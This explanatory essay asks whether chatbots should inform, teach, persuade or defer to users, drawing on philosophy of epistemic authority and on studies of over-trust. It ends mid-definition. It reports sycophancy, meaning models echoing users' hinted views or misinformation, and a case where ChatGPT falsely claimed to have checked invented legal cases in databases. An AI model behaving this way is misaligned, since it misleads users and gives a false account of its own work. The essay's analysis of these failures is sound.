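# Should chatbots teach users or defer to them? Trust, persuasion and authority on contested questions

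## Four ways a chatbot can answer, and who defers to whom

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to reply to almost anything a person writes. People use them to draft emails and fix code, but also to ask what is true, what a symptom means, whether to leave a partner and how to vote. Some of those questions have a right answer that the user doesn't know, while others are contested even among well-informed people. Philosophers, computer scientists and chatbot developers disagree about how a chatbot should handle each kind, and in particular about when it should correct a user and when it should defer.

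A user might ask a chatbot, "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" Economists have argued about this for decades, partly because theory allows both answers. If many employers compete for the same workers, a legal minimum above the going wage makes some workers cost more than they bring in, so employers hire fewer of them. But when one or two employers dominate local hiring, they can pay workers less than they bring in, and a modest minimum can then raise pay without destroying jobs. The effect depends on the place, the trade and the size of the increase.

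A model can inform this user by explaining both mechanisms and reporting what studies of past increases found and where they conflict, without trying to lead the user to a particular conclusion.

It can also teach, which means answering so that the user can judge the next such question without the model. A reply might invent two neighbouring counties with 1,000 restaurant jobs each. One raises its minimum wage and has 1,010 jobs a year later, while the other leaves its minimum alone and has 1,030. A loss of 20 jobs is a better estimate of the increase's effect than a gain of ten, because the second county shows roughly what would have happened without it. A user who works that out has learned how economists read much of the evidence, and can probably also spot the method's weakness, which is that the counties may differ in other ways.

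The model can also try to persuade the user. It starts from a conclusion, such as that minimum wages destroy jobs, and picks the facts and arguments that will lead the user to it. Every sentence may be true, but the model includes studies that found job losses and leaves out those that found none.

Finally, the model can take its answer from the user. Suppose the message had begun "My boss says he'll have to let two of us go." A model that treats this as a sign that the user wants a yes will answer yes, and it will answer no to someone who opened with a complaint about stingy employers. A single reply is often not enough to distinguish this from persuasion, since the two can match word for word. The difference appears when the question is asked again with the opposite hint. A model that follows the user reverses its answer, while a persuading model keeps its conclusion and an informing model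 keeps the substance of its reply.

The user then asks, "So how should I vote on it?" A model that replies "Vote no" is instructing, or telling the user what to do. Chatbots sometimes do this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on Americans who consulted chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections, and in one case Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

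Deciding how to vote requires weighing priorities, which the question about jobs did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, everyone accepted that an increase would raise pay for 98 of every 100 low-paid workers and put the other two out of work. One voter finds that trade-off acceptable. Another thinks no law should take away anyone's job so that others can have a raise, and a third objects to the state setting wages at all, whatever the effects. None of them has made a factual mistake, and further study would not settle their disagreement. A model that replies "Vote no" without asking about the user's priorities has either guessed them or used different ones. It could instead explain which vote fits which priorities and leave the weighing to the user.

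The factual part and the part about values can't be completely separated. "Cost jobs" may mean dismissals, shorter hours, or jobs that are never created, and choosing which of these to count requires a judgement about what matters.

### Deference in two directions

A user defers to a model when she accepts an answer because the model gave it, without weighing the reasons. A model defers to a user when it goes along with the user's view or wishes. Neither is wrong in itself. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and believes the reply is probably being reasonable. When a user asks for the case against the minimum wage for a debating club, a model that drafts it is doing its job.

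Both kinds of deference, by chatbots to users and by users to chatbots, also cause problems. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research showing that models tend to accept users' misinformation rather than contradict them. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Users, in turn, trust an answer more when it has citations, even random ones, which suggests that few people open them.

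Both failures can occur in one conversation. The worker whose boss has threatened layoffs hints at the answer he expects, and the model gives it. He mistakes this fluent, well-organised restatement of his own suspicion for an independent judgment and grows more confident, though he has no new evidence. When he asks how to vote, the model builds on the view it has already agreed with, and he follows its advice. He has no easy way of seeing that the advice rests on his own opinion.

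A model can have good reason to consider who is asking. Clark and colleagues give the example of whether it is all right to eat with your left hand, which is fine in most places but impolite in India. A model that gives an Indian user a different answer is responding to a fact about her situation rather than to her opinions.

Users also have legitimate wishes about the form of an answer, which Clark and colleagues model as a profile, E_u = ⟨r_u, p_u, t_u⟩. The number r_u records how the user trades error against ignorance, from 0 for someone who would rather miss things than hear anything false to 1 for someone who wants the widest coverage and will accept mistakes. The term p_u ranks possible replies by preference, and t_u lists the aids, such as citations, that the user wants for judging how far to rely on a reply. The system has a profile of the same form, E_s, and a problem arises when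 the distance between the two exceeds some threshold, d(E_u, E_s) > θ. The ranking is risky because a user may prefer a reply for its clarity or because it agrees with him, and the formula does not distinguish between these reasons. Clark and colleagues therefore warn that tailoring replies to preferences at the expense of everything else may produce sycophancy.

### What shapes an answer

The reply a user gets depends on several layers of decisions, most of which the user can't see. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. From this the model learns facts, arguments on every side of the minimum wage debate, and whatever slant the collection has. At this stage it will continue whatever text it is given, whether an economics lecture or an angry forum post.

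Post-training then turns this text-predictor into something that answers questions. In one common method, raters compare or score the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This improves the replies, but the model also picks up the raters' tastes. If they even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user over replies that correct the user, the model can learn to agree.

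A company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A tutoring firm might tell the model to hold back the solution until the pupil has tried the problem. A trade association could tell the same model to emphasize job losses, and users of its website might never know.

Some developers also publish behaviour documents, which state how they want their models to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict, the model should follow the one with the highest authority. A few hard rules apply whatever anyone asks. Everything else is a default, and some defaults are easier to change than others. A model may adjust its tone on a hint, but only an explicit instruction can override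 truthfulness and objectivity. So the remark about the boss should not change the answer about jobs, but an explicit request for a one-sided brief may.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating good judgement to laying down rules, partly because they think that training on a narrow rule has broad effects. Their example is a model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. Such a model might come to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the person's needs. They also distinguish helpfulness from pleasing the user, which applies directly to the worker and his hint. The two companies' documents also have different readers, since OpenAI addresses the Model Spec mainly to people, who can then tell a bug from an intended behaviour,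 whereas Anthropic addresses the constitution mainly to Claude and uses it in training.

Both documents are better evidence of what a developer intends than of what its models do. The Model Spec usually describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave up to three months ahead. OpenAI concedes that training can't cover every situation and can teach things nobody intended, and that a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then give wrong ones in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith likewise accept that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

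Product features also affect the answer. A chatbot with memory may recall from a conversation last month that the user runs a café, which gives it a hint even when today's question contains none. Custom instructions have a similar effect, but users provide these hints openly by describing once how they want the chatbot to reply. With web search, the reply depends on which pages the search finds. It also includes links, which may raise users' confidence more than the search raises accuracy, since even random citations can increase trust.

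### How many people, and how large an effect

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than a billion monthly users of the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures can't be meaningfully added together, because many people use both products and OpenAI counts weekly users while Alphabet counts monthly ones.

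The clearest data on what people ask chatbots about comes from the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* reports that about half of them use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* breaks the survey down by purpose: 42% of adults search for information with a chatbot, 20% get medical advice, 13% get news, and 10% look for emotional support or advice. These shares are roughly twice as high among chatbot users. About three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots make them less informed. These answers are people's own impressions, and people with wrong information also tend to feel informed.

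OpenAI classifies messages instead of surveying people. In its *Signals individual data* (2026), "asking" covers requests for information or clarification, "doing" covers requests for a piece of work, and "expressing" covers views and feelings from users who want nothing back. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is the largest category outside work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at roughly a tenth of all messages, which would be some 250 million a day.

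Politics is a smaller part of chatbot use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from caucusai, reported that 15% of 1,892 registered US voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. The gap suggests that people are warier of being guided by chatbots than of getting information from them, but only weakly, because the first figure measures use and the second measures comfort.

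How much any of this matters depends on how far a conversation moves people's views, which researchers usually measure in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a group's scores are. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that a minimum wage reduces employment, and their scores average 50 with an SD of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 30 and 70. Another group, similar in every way, talks to a chatbot first and averages 54. The effect is 4 points divided by 20, or 0.2 SD, which puts the middle person in the chatbot group above about 58% of the people who had no such conversation. Researchers can use SDs to compare studies that used different scales, but the size of the effect in SDs also depends on how much people in the group differ. Among people whose SD was only 10, the same 4 points would be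 0.4 SD.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels are a poor guide to importance. If people vote against a minimum-wage measure whenever they score above 50, an effect of 0.2 SD turns an even split into 58 to 42 against among those who talked to the chatbot. If they make up 15% of voters, the overall "no" share rises by about 1.2 percentage points. That would rarely change the result unless the vote was close. The calculation also assumes that every chatbot pushes the same way and that the effect lasts until polling day.

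People also ask the minimum wage question for different reasons. A pupil has an exam on the subject next week. A café owner deciding whether to hire a second cook wants an estimate for her town, and a lesson on how to compare counties would only irritate her. A speechwriter who made up her mind years ago needs the best case for one side by five o'clock. A voter may want the facts, or may want someone to tell him what to do. The right way to answer therefore depends on the question, the user and the purpose. For the café owner, much depends on whether she can rely on the model's estimate without checking it.

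## When it is reasonable to believe a chatbot on its word

The café owner has no evidence of her own about what a higher minimum wage would do in her town, so if she accepts the model's estimate without checking it, she is taking the model's word for it. This is ordinary, since most of what anyone believes rests on someone else's word. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

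In such cases, as Hardwig describes them, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons concern A, such as A's training or the inquiry A has carried out. They are not evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has looked into it. The chain can be longer, as when a patient asks her doctor which cardiologist to see, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

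Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layman can raise an objection, but only the expert can tell whether it is any good, so the layman may have to give it up even if it still seems right to him. But Hardwig allows the layman to refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or bowing to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig says the layman should suspend judgement if he can.

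### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is a source whose word is, or is treated as, a sufficient reason to believe something. The most influential account of it grew out of political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers, roughly, that an authority must serve the people who obey it, which means that following its directives must help them act on the reasons they already have more successfully than if they judged each case themselves.

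Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that another person's belief has authority for someone who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out herself. Once she has made that judgement, the authority's belief should replace her other reasons for and against, not just be added to them. Philosophers call this the preemption thesis. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

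The authority need not be a person. Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, treats even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense, although she thinks trust between people creates a stronger kind of authority.

Raz uses an argument about track records to explain why one should replace one's own reasons with an authority's word rather than weigh it along with them. For example, suppose a user answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and a model does so 90% of the time. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the model is no more likely to err on the questions the user gets wrong than on the others. Both are then right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of questions, and the other cells in the first column are calculated the same way.

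| Out of 100 questions | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 |
| Only the model right | 27 | 18 |
| Only the user right | 7 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |
| They disagree | 34 | 46 |
| Model right when they disagree | about 79% | about 39% |

A user who always keeps her own answer gets 70 right. If she defers to the model in a random half of the 34 disagreements, she gets 80. She reaches the model's 90 only if she defers every time. Zagzebski describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject predicts the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

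Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, finds two gaps in this argument. First, a user could weigh her own reasons and still follow the model every time, if she gave its word enough weight to always outweigh them. Second, following it every time isn't the best policy, because she could make an exception when she is certain that it is wrong. Suppose she is certain in 5 of the 34 disagreements, perhaps because the questions are about her own street, and is right in 4 of them. If she keeps her own answer in those 5 and defers in the other 29, she gets 93 right, more than the model does. This policy depends on her certainty being fairly reliable. If she is right in only 1 of the 5, she gets 87 and would have done better to defer every time.

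Preemption also has trouble with absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey replies that the patient has then weighed the doctor's word against what she already knew. A cult member whose background beliefs all come from the leader would notice nothing wrong, and the theory would have to call his beliefs rational.

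Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers. An expert's word is evidence, often very strong, to be weighed with the rest, much as jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then decide. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, still defends a narrower version of preemption, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. In practice, this is close to Lackey's policy of deferring except when certain. For chatbots, some such exception seems necessary, because a model that is usually right can still make a mistake that an ordinary user would spot.

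The second column of the table raises a bigger difficulty. Suppose the model's accuracy falls to 60% in one domain, say local licensing rules, while the user's stays at 70%. The model is now right in only about 39% of their disagreements, and a user who always defers gets 60% of these questions right instead of the 70% she would have got alone. If half her questions come from each domain, she would get 80% right overall by deferring only where the model is strong, and 75% by always deferring. She could not learn this from the model's overall accuracy, because 75% still beats her own 70% and so seems to favour always deferring. She needs to know how reliable the model is on the kind of question she is asking.

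### The argument for deferring to a chatbot

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The model is more reliable than the user on this kind of question.
2. The user can know that it is.
3. No better source is at hand.
4. So the user should defer.

The model is almost certainly more reliable than the user on the boiling point of ethanol and a great many other factual questions, but it is harder to say where this stops. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that it makes no sense to give a chatbot a single percentage for accuracy, because the figure depends on the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. He asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a name used in only a handful of philosophy papers. When he asked about it without any lead-in, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a better-known related argument, it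 often answered that well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis itself, many of them terrible. In one exchange it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although neither Popper nor Lewis is in the name.

Magnus used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, so his examples are weak evidence of how often current models do this. He also argues that accuracy can vary within a single conversation and that a developer can change the model between visits, and these points are less likely to become outdated. A user who learned last spring how far to trust a chatbot may be relying on experience with a different model.

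### How a user could know

Even if the model is more reliable, the user needs some way to tell. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Magnus examines the methods people use to judge claims online and finds that most of them fail with chatbots. The two lists overlap a good deal, and together they suggest that it is hard, but not impossible, for a user to tell whether a chatbot is reliable.

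A novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other has no answer. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he is wary of quickness and polish, which a good debater can acquire without knowing more. The sign is even weaker with chatbots. People who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics, so their fluency is some evidence that they know the subject. Magnus points out that a language model learns the style of experts directly from their writing, and writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

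The content of a chatbot's reply can be a reason to doubt it, as with Popper and Lewis, but plausible content is not enough reason to believe it. When little is at stake, it may be reasonable to believe a person who sincerely says something plausible, because people usually say when they are guessing. Magnus holds that chatbots don't distinguish guesses from other claims. Models do hedge some of their answers, though, and experiments are needed to determine how informative those hedges are.

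Another common method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, because her knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the listener's does. Magnus's exchange about the thesis shows how the method can fail with a chatbot. A philosopher who knew the better-known argument would have been reassured by a good answer and then misled by the next one.

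Asking around helps only if the sources are partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. In general, the agreement of a second source, Y, with a first source, X, supports a hypothesis H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

In words, Y must be more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Asking the same chatbot twice does poorly by this standard, and so may asking two chatbots that learned from much the same text. (When millions of people take their answer from one model, their agreement is likewise worth no more than its single reply.)

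The condition also explains what goes wrong when the worker, X in the formula, hints to the model, Y, at the answer he wants. If their errors were independent, with the accuracies in the first column of the table, they would agree on 66 questions out of 100 and both be right on 63 of those, so the model's agreement would raise the chance that he is right from 70% to about 95%. If the model just repeats his answer, the two probabilities in the formula are equal and the chance stays at 70%, though the reply may look the same to him.

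Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't check the expert's answers at first, but many questions become easy later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, the café owner might note what the chatbot tells her about taxes and permits, and later compare it with what her accountant and the town hall say. Even a short record is informative. A model that is right 60% of the time will get at least nine out of ten such questions right only about one time in twenty, whereas a model that is right 90% of the time will do so about three times in four. This works only if the questions are of one kind and the developer hasn't changed the model in the meantime.

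Her record on permits doesn't help her with the minimum wage, because it is little evidence of the model's skill at estimating a policy's effect on jobs. She will see how many jobs her town has a year after the increase, but not how many it would have had without one, so no later event will show her whether the estimate was right. She has to rely on people who can judge the method, which means finding another authority, as in Hardwig's chain.

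### Interests and accountability

Goldman thinks an expert's interests matter and are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This kind of evidence is harder to get for a chatbot. The café owner may know which company made the model, but she can't see the system prompt if she is using the model through a trade association's website.

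People also trust one another partly because a speaker has something to lose. A doctor can lose her licence, and people soon stop listening to a neighbour who invents road closures. A model has no licence or social standing to lose. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, concludes that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce.

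People can reasonably rely on a chatbot even though it can't be held personally accountable, just as they rely on a thermometer. Accountability matters mainly as some evidence that a stranger whose record the listener doesn't know will take care. A chatbot's developer has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to make the model good overall but is weak evidence about any single reply. Without personal accountability, the user needs more evidence of other kinds, and a long enough record can supply it.

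Lackey has a different sort of answerability in mind. In one of her cases an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct and Matilda knows it, but she has seen none of the test results and could not answer his questions. Lackey thinks an expert in that position should not make a flat assertion. Unlike Matilda, a chatbot can nearly always reply to a follow-up question, but the reply may have no basis. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a user can check a claim by opening the links rather than relying, as the lawyer did, on the chatbot's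 assurance.

### Other sources, and not deciding

Magnus argues that anyone who plans to consult only one source has little reason to choose a chatbot, because the internet offers more trustworthy sources that are just as easy to reach. This is a fair point about a train timetable, but it is weaker when the alternative is reading a two-hundred-page report or waiting three weeks for an appointment. Hardwig observes that even a lesser expert's opinion is usually better than a layman's own, so a source can deserve belief without being the best one. How much searching is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

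The user can also suspend judgement. Arnon Keren raised this option against the track-record argument, and Zagzebski grants that it matters how someone weighs missing a truth against believing a falsehood. For a rough calculation from the table, let a true belief be worth 1, a false one −c, and suspended judgement 0. When the user and the 90% model disagree, the model is right in 27 cases out of 34 and wrong in 7, so adopting its answer is worth (27 − 7c)/34 on average. This is positive as long as c is below 27/7, or about 3.9. Someone settling a pub argument should therefore take the model's word, but someone about to mix two cleaning products should read the label, because a false belief there might be a hundred times worse than a true one is good.

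### Whether a chatbot can testify at all

Philosophers use "testimony" for any act of telling, from a witness statement to directions in the street. Most accounts require the speaker to intend to communicate something. Magnus adds the usual requirements for trusting a speaker, competence and sincerity, and argues that a chatbot can't meet them because it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers therefore call its replies quasi-testimony.

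Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, hold that listeners have some reason to believe a plain assertion even when they know nothing about the speaker, unless they have stronger reasons not to. This default may not apply to a chatbot's reply if the reply isn't an assertion. DuVall (2026) concludes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can be a credible expert under limited conditions, but that none of the three main theories of testimony justifies believing something merely because the model says it.

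According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Rico Hauswald's 2025 work observes that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify, and proposes an account of epistemic authority that fits this practice. On this account, an AI system can be an authority because of the role it plays in people's inquiries, whatever mental features it lacks. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, denies that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise, or that people have a duty to rely on its predictions.

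Bell doubts that redefining the terms helps much. He would keep them as they are and reason about a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, while noting where the comparison fails. Robin Hill, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that a reply does at least convey what many people say on the topic. That is useful to know, but only to the extent that those people are diverse and coherent.

A user who has good evidence of the model's reliability in the domain can rely on it as she would on an instrument, so this dispute makes little difference to her. It matters most for someone who has no such evidence. He may be entitled to believe a stranger who tells him the way to the station, but it is doubtful that he is equally entitled to believe a chatbot he has never used before.

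### Being right and understanding why

Suppose a physicist tells Hardwig that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks her credentials, which are superb, and believes her, though he has no idea what a quark is. He may know that it is true, if people can know things secondhand, but he could not explain it or use it to work anything out. Zagzebski, who defends taking even moral beliefs on authority, accepts that testimony can't give someone moral understanding, though other people can help them towards it.

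The 70/90 calculation counts only right answers, so it doesn't measure this loss. Lackey's adviser is better placed to prevent it, because someone giving advice has a reason to explain. Lackey also asks what happens to someone who has relied entirely on an authority and then loses faith in it. That person has had no need to gather evidence or hear objections, so they are left with very little.

The café owner could have a milder version of this problem even if she never stops trusting the model. Suppose it told her, correctly, that the increase would eliminate almost no jobs in her town, because one large warehouse hires most of the low-paid workers and has been able to keep their wages down. She remembers the estimate but not the reason, so when the warehouse closes a year later, she doesn't realize that the estimate may be out of date.

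## Relying on a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants

Over-trust means relying on a source more than its accuracy on a given kind of question warrants. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove over-trust, because anyone who follows a source that is right 95% of the time will sometimes be misled. Identifying it requires looking at how a person responds to many answers, both right and wrong.

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. He accepts replies that read well, and the wrong replies read as well as the right ones.

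| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 64 | 16 |
| 20 wrong answers | 16 | 4 |

Ben accepts 80 of 100 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. On average his trust seems to match the model's accuracy, but he accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, four times in five. Researchers usually call the 16 wrong answers he accepted over-reliance. The 16 right answers he rejected are the opposite error, under-trust. People also make this error when they discount a chatbot because it disagrees with them. The two errors cancel out in Ben's total. Anna asks the same questions and accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. She also accepts 80 in all, so nobody could tell her from Ben using only the model's accuracy and the number of answers each accepted.

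A model can also be much less accurate in one domain than its overall accuracy figure suggests, as with the licensing rules in the earlier example. If 25 of Ben's questions were about local permits, the model might have answered only 10 of those correctly, but 70 of the other 75.

A person can depend on a chatbot without trusting it too much. Askell and Carlsmith compare this to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people do without being able to verify much of what they learn. They consider such dependence healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Ben's trust doesn't respond, because if an update cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, he would still accept 80 answers in 100, while Anna would accept about 58 instead of 80. Askell and Carlsmith also ask whether a person would endorse their reliance on reflection. Someone who wants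 working code and doesn't want to learn programming probably would, but Ben probably wouldn't once he had seen the table.

### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

When people can judge only by the reply, most are closer to Ben than to Anna. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of one chatbot conversation to each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The conversation was about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and some people saw a right answer while others saw a wrong one. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and a maximum daily dose of 7,400 mg for the drug, when the correct maximum was 2,400 mg.

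People rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The difference is 0.16 SD, so a right answer with the median rating scored higher than only about 56% of wrong answers. People were a little warier of the medical answers, but this sort of wariness lowers trust in correct doses as well as dangerous ones.

The researchers then told each person whether the answer had been right and asked again how far they would trust the chatbot. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to 1.9 SD. So people cared a great deal about accuracy but could hardly detect it. However, they were judging a reply to someone else's question from a screenshot and could not look anything up, so the experiment measures how well people can judge a reply by reading it, not what they would do at home.

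In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people in a laboratory tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could choose whether to consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

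Participants consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person hands over one task as part of their own reasoning. Participants who had the assistant were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to get more wrong answers.

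The figure of 79.8% makes the damage look worse than it was. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. A better measure is how many puzzles people solved, including those on which they didn't consult the assistant. That share rose to 71.0% when the assistant had the right answer and fell to 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The average of the two is about 51%, so people did slightly better with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with none. If they used it the same way whatever its accuracy, it would help as long as it was right on a share p of the puzzles such that

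71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8,

which means any p above about 36%. Over-trust is therefore compatible with being better off overall. It still has a cost, because people who could tell when the assistant was wrong would have kept the gain and avoided the loss.

Shaw and Nave changed the conditions in two further experiments. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among them, those who used the assistant at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 33% when they had to work without it. In the other, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. Performance changed, but wrong advice still lowered it. In the first experiment, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were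 less likely to.

### Why wrong answers convince people

A model's fluency makes wrong answers sound right, and it also hides changes in the kind of claim a reply is making. In the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot’s answer* (2026), the librarian Leo Lo sorts AI answers into four types: factual, interpretive, constructive (such as a eulogy or a lesson plan) and strategic (advice on what to do). He asked Google whether he should take a daily aspirin. A reader can look up the medical guideline on aspirin, but whether it suits her depends on her age, her heart and her risk of bleeding. A reply can move from the guideline to the advice in the same tone, and a reader who has come to trust the sentences she can check may then trust the rest as well.

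In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found a chatbot's false health information more credible when its style was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received a reply containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

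Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens a common belief that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. Readers of a general web page have to work out whether it applies to their case, whereas a chatbot appears to have done this already. But every answer in this experiment was false, so the experiment covers only the bottom row of Ben's table. A conversational tone might raise trust in true answers by just as much, which would make people more trusting in general but no worse at telling true from false.

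Confident wording also affects how accurate people think an answer is. Many of the people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a label, percentage or phrase signalling high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On average, these people rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the arbitrary signal changed their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Longer replies may have a similar effect because they contain more details, each of which can look like a sign of knowledge.

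All of this would matter less if people consistently checked what chatbots tell them. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users. About 95% said they verify at least some of a chatbot's claims, usually by searching online or looking at the sources, but only 14 people said they always do. One interviewee said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

Not checking a chatbot's answer is often a reasonable choice. If checking an answer takes five minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who checks everything spends an average of 100 minutes for every error she catches. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, finding each error takes her an average of 500 minutes. It therefore makes sense to check a better model less often, but she will then miss a larger share of its remaining errors.

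### How often models guess

A model that doesn't have an answer can say so or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

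wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

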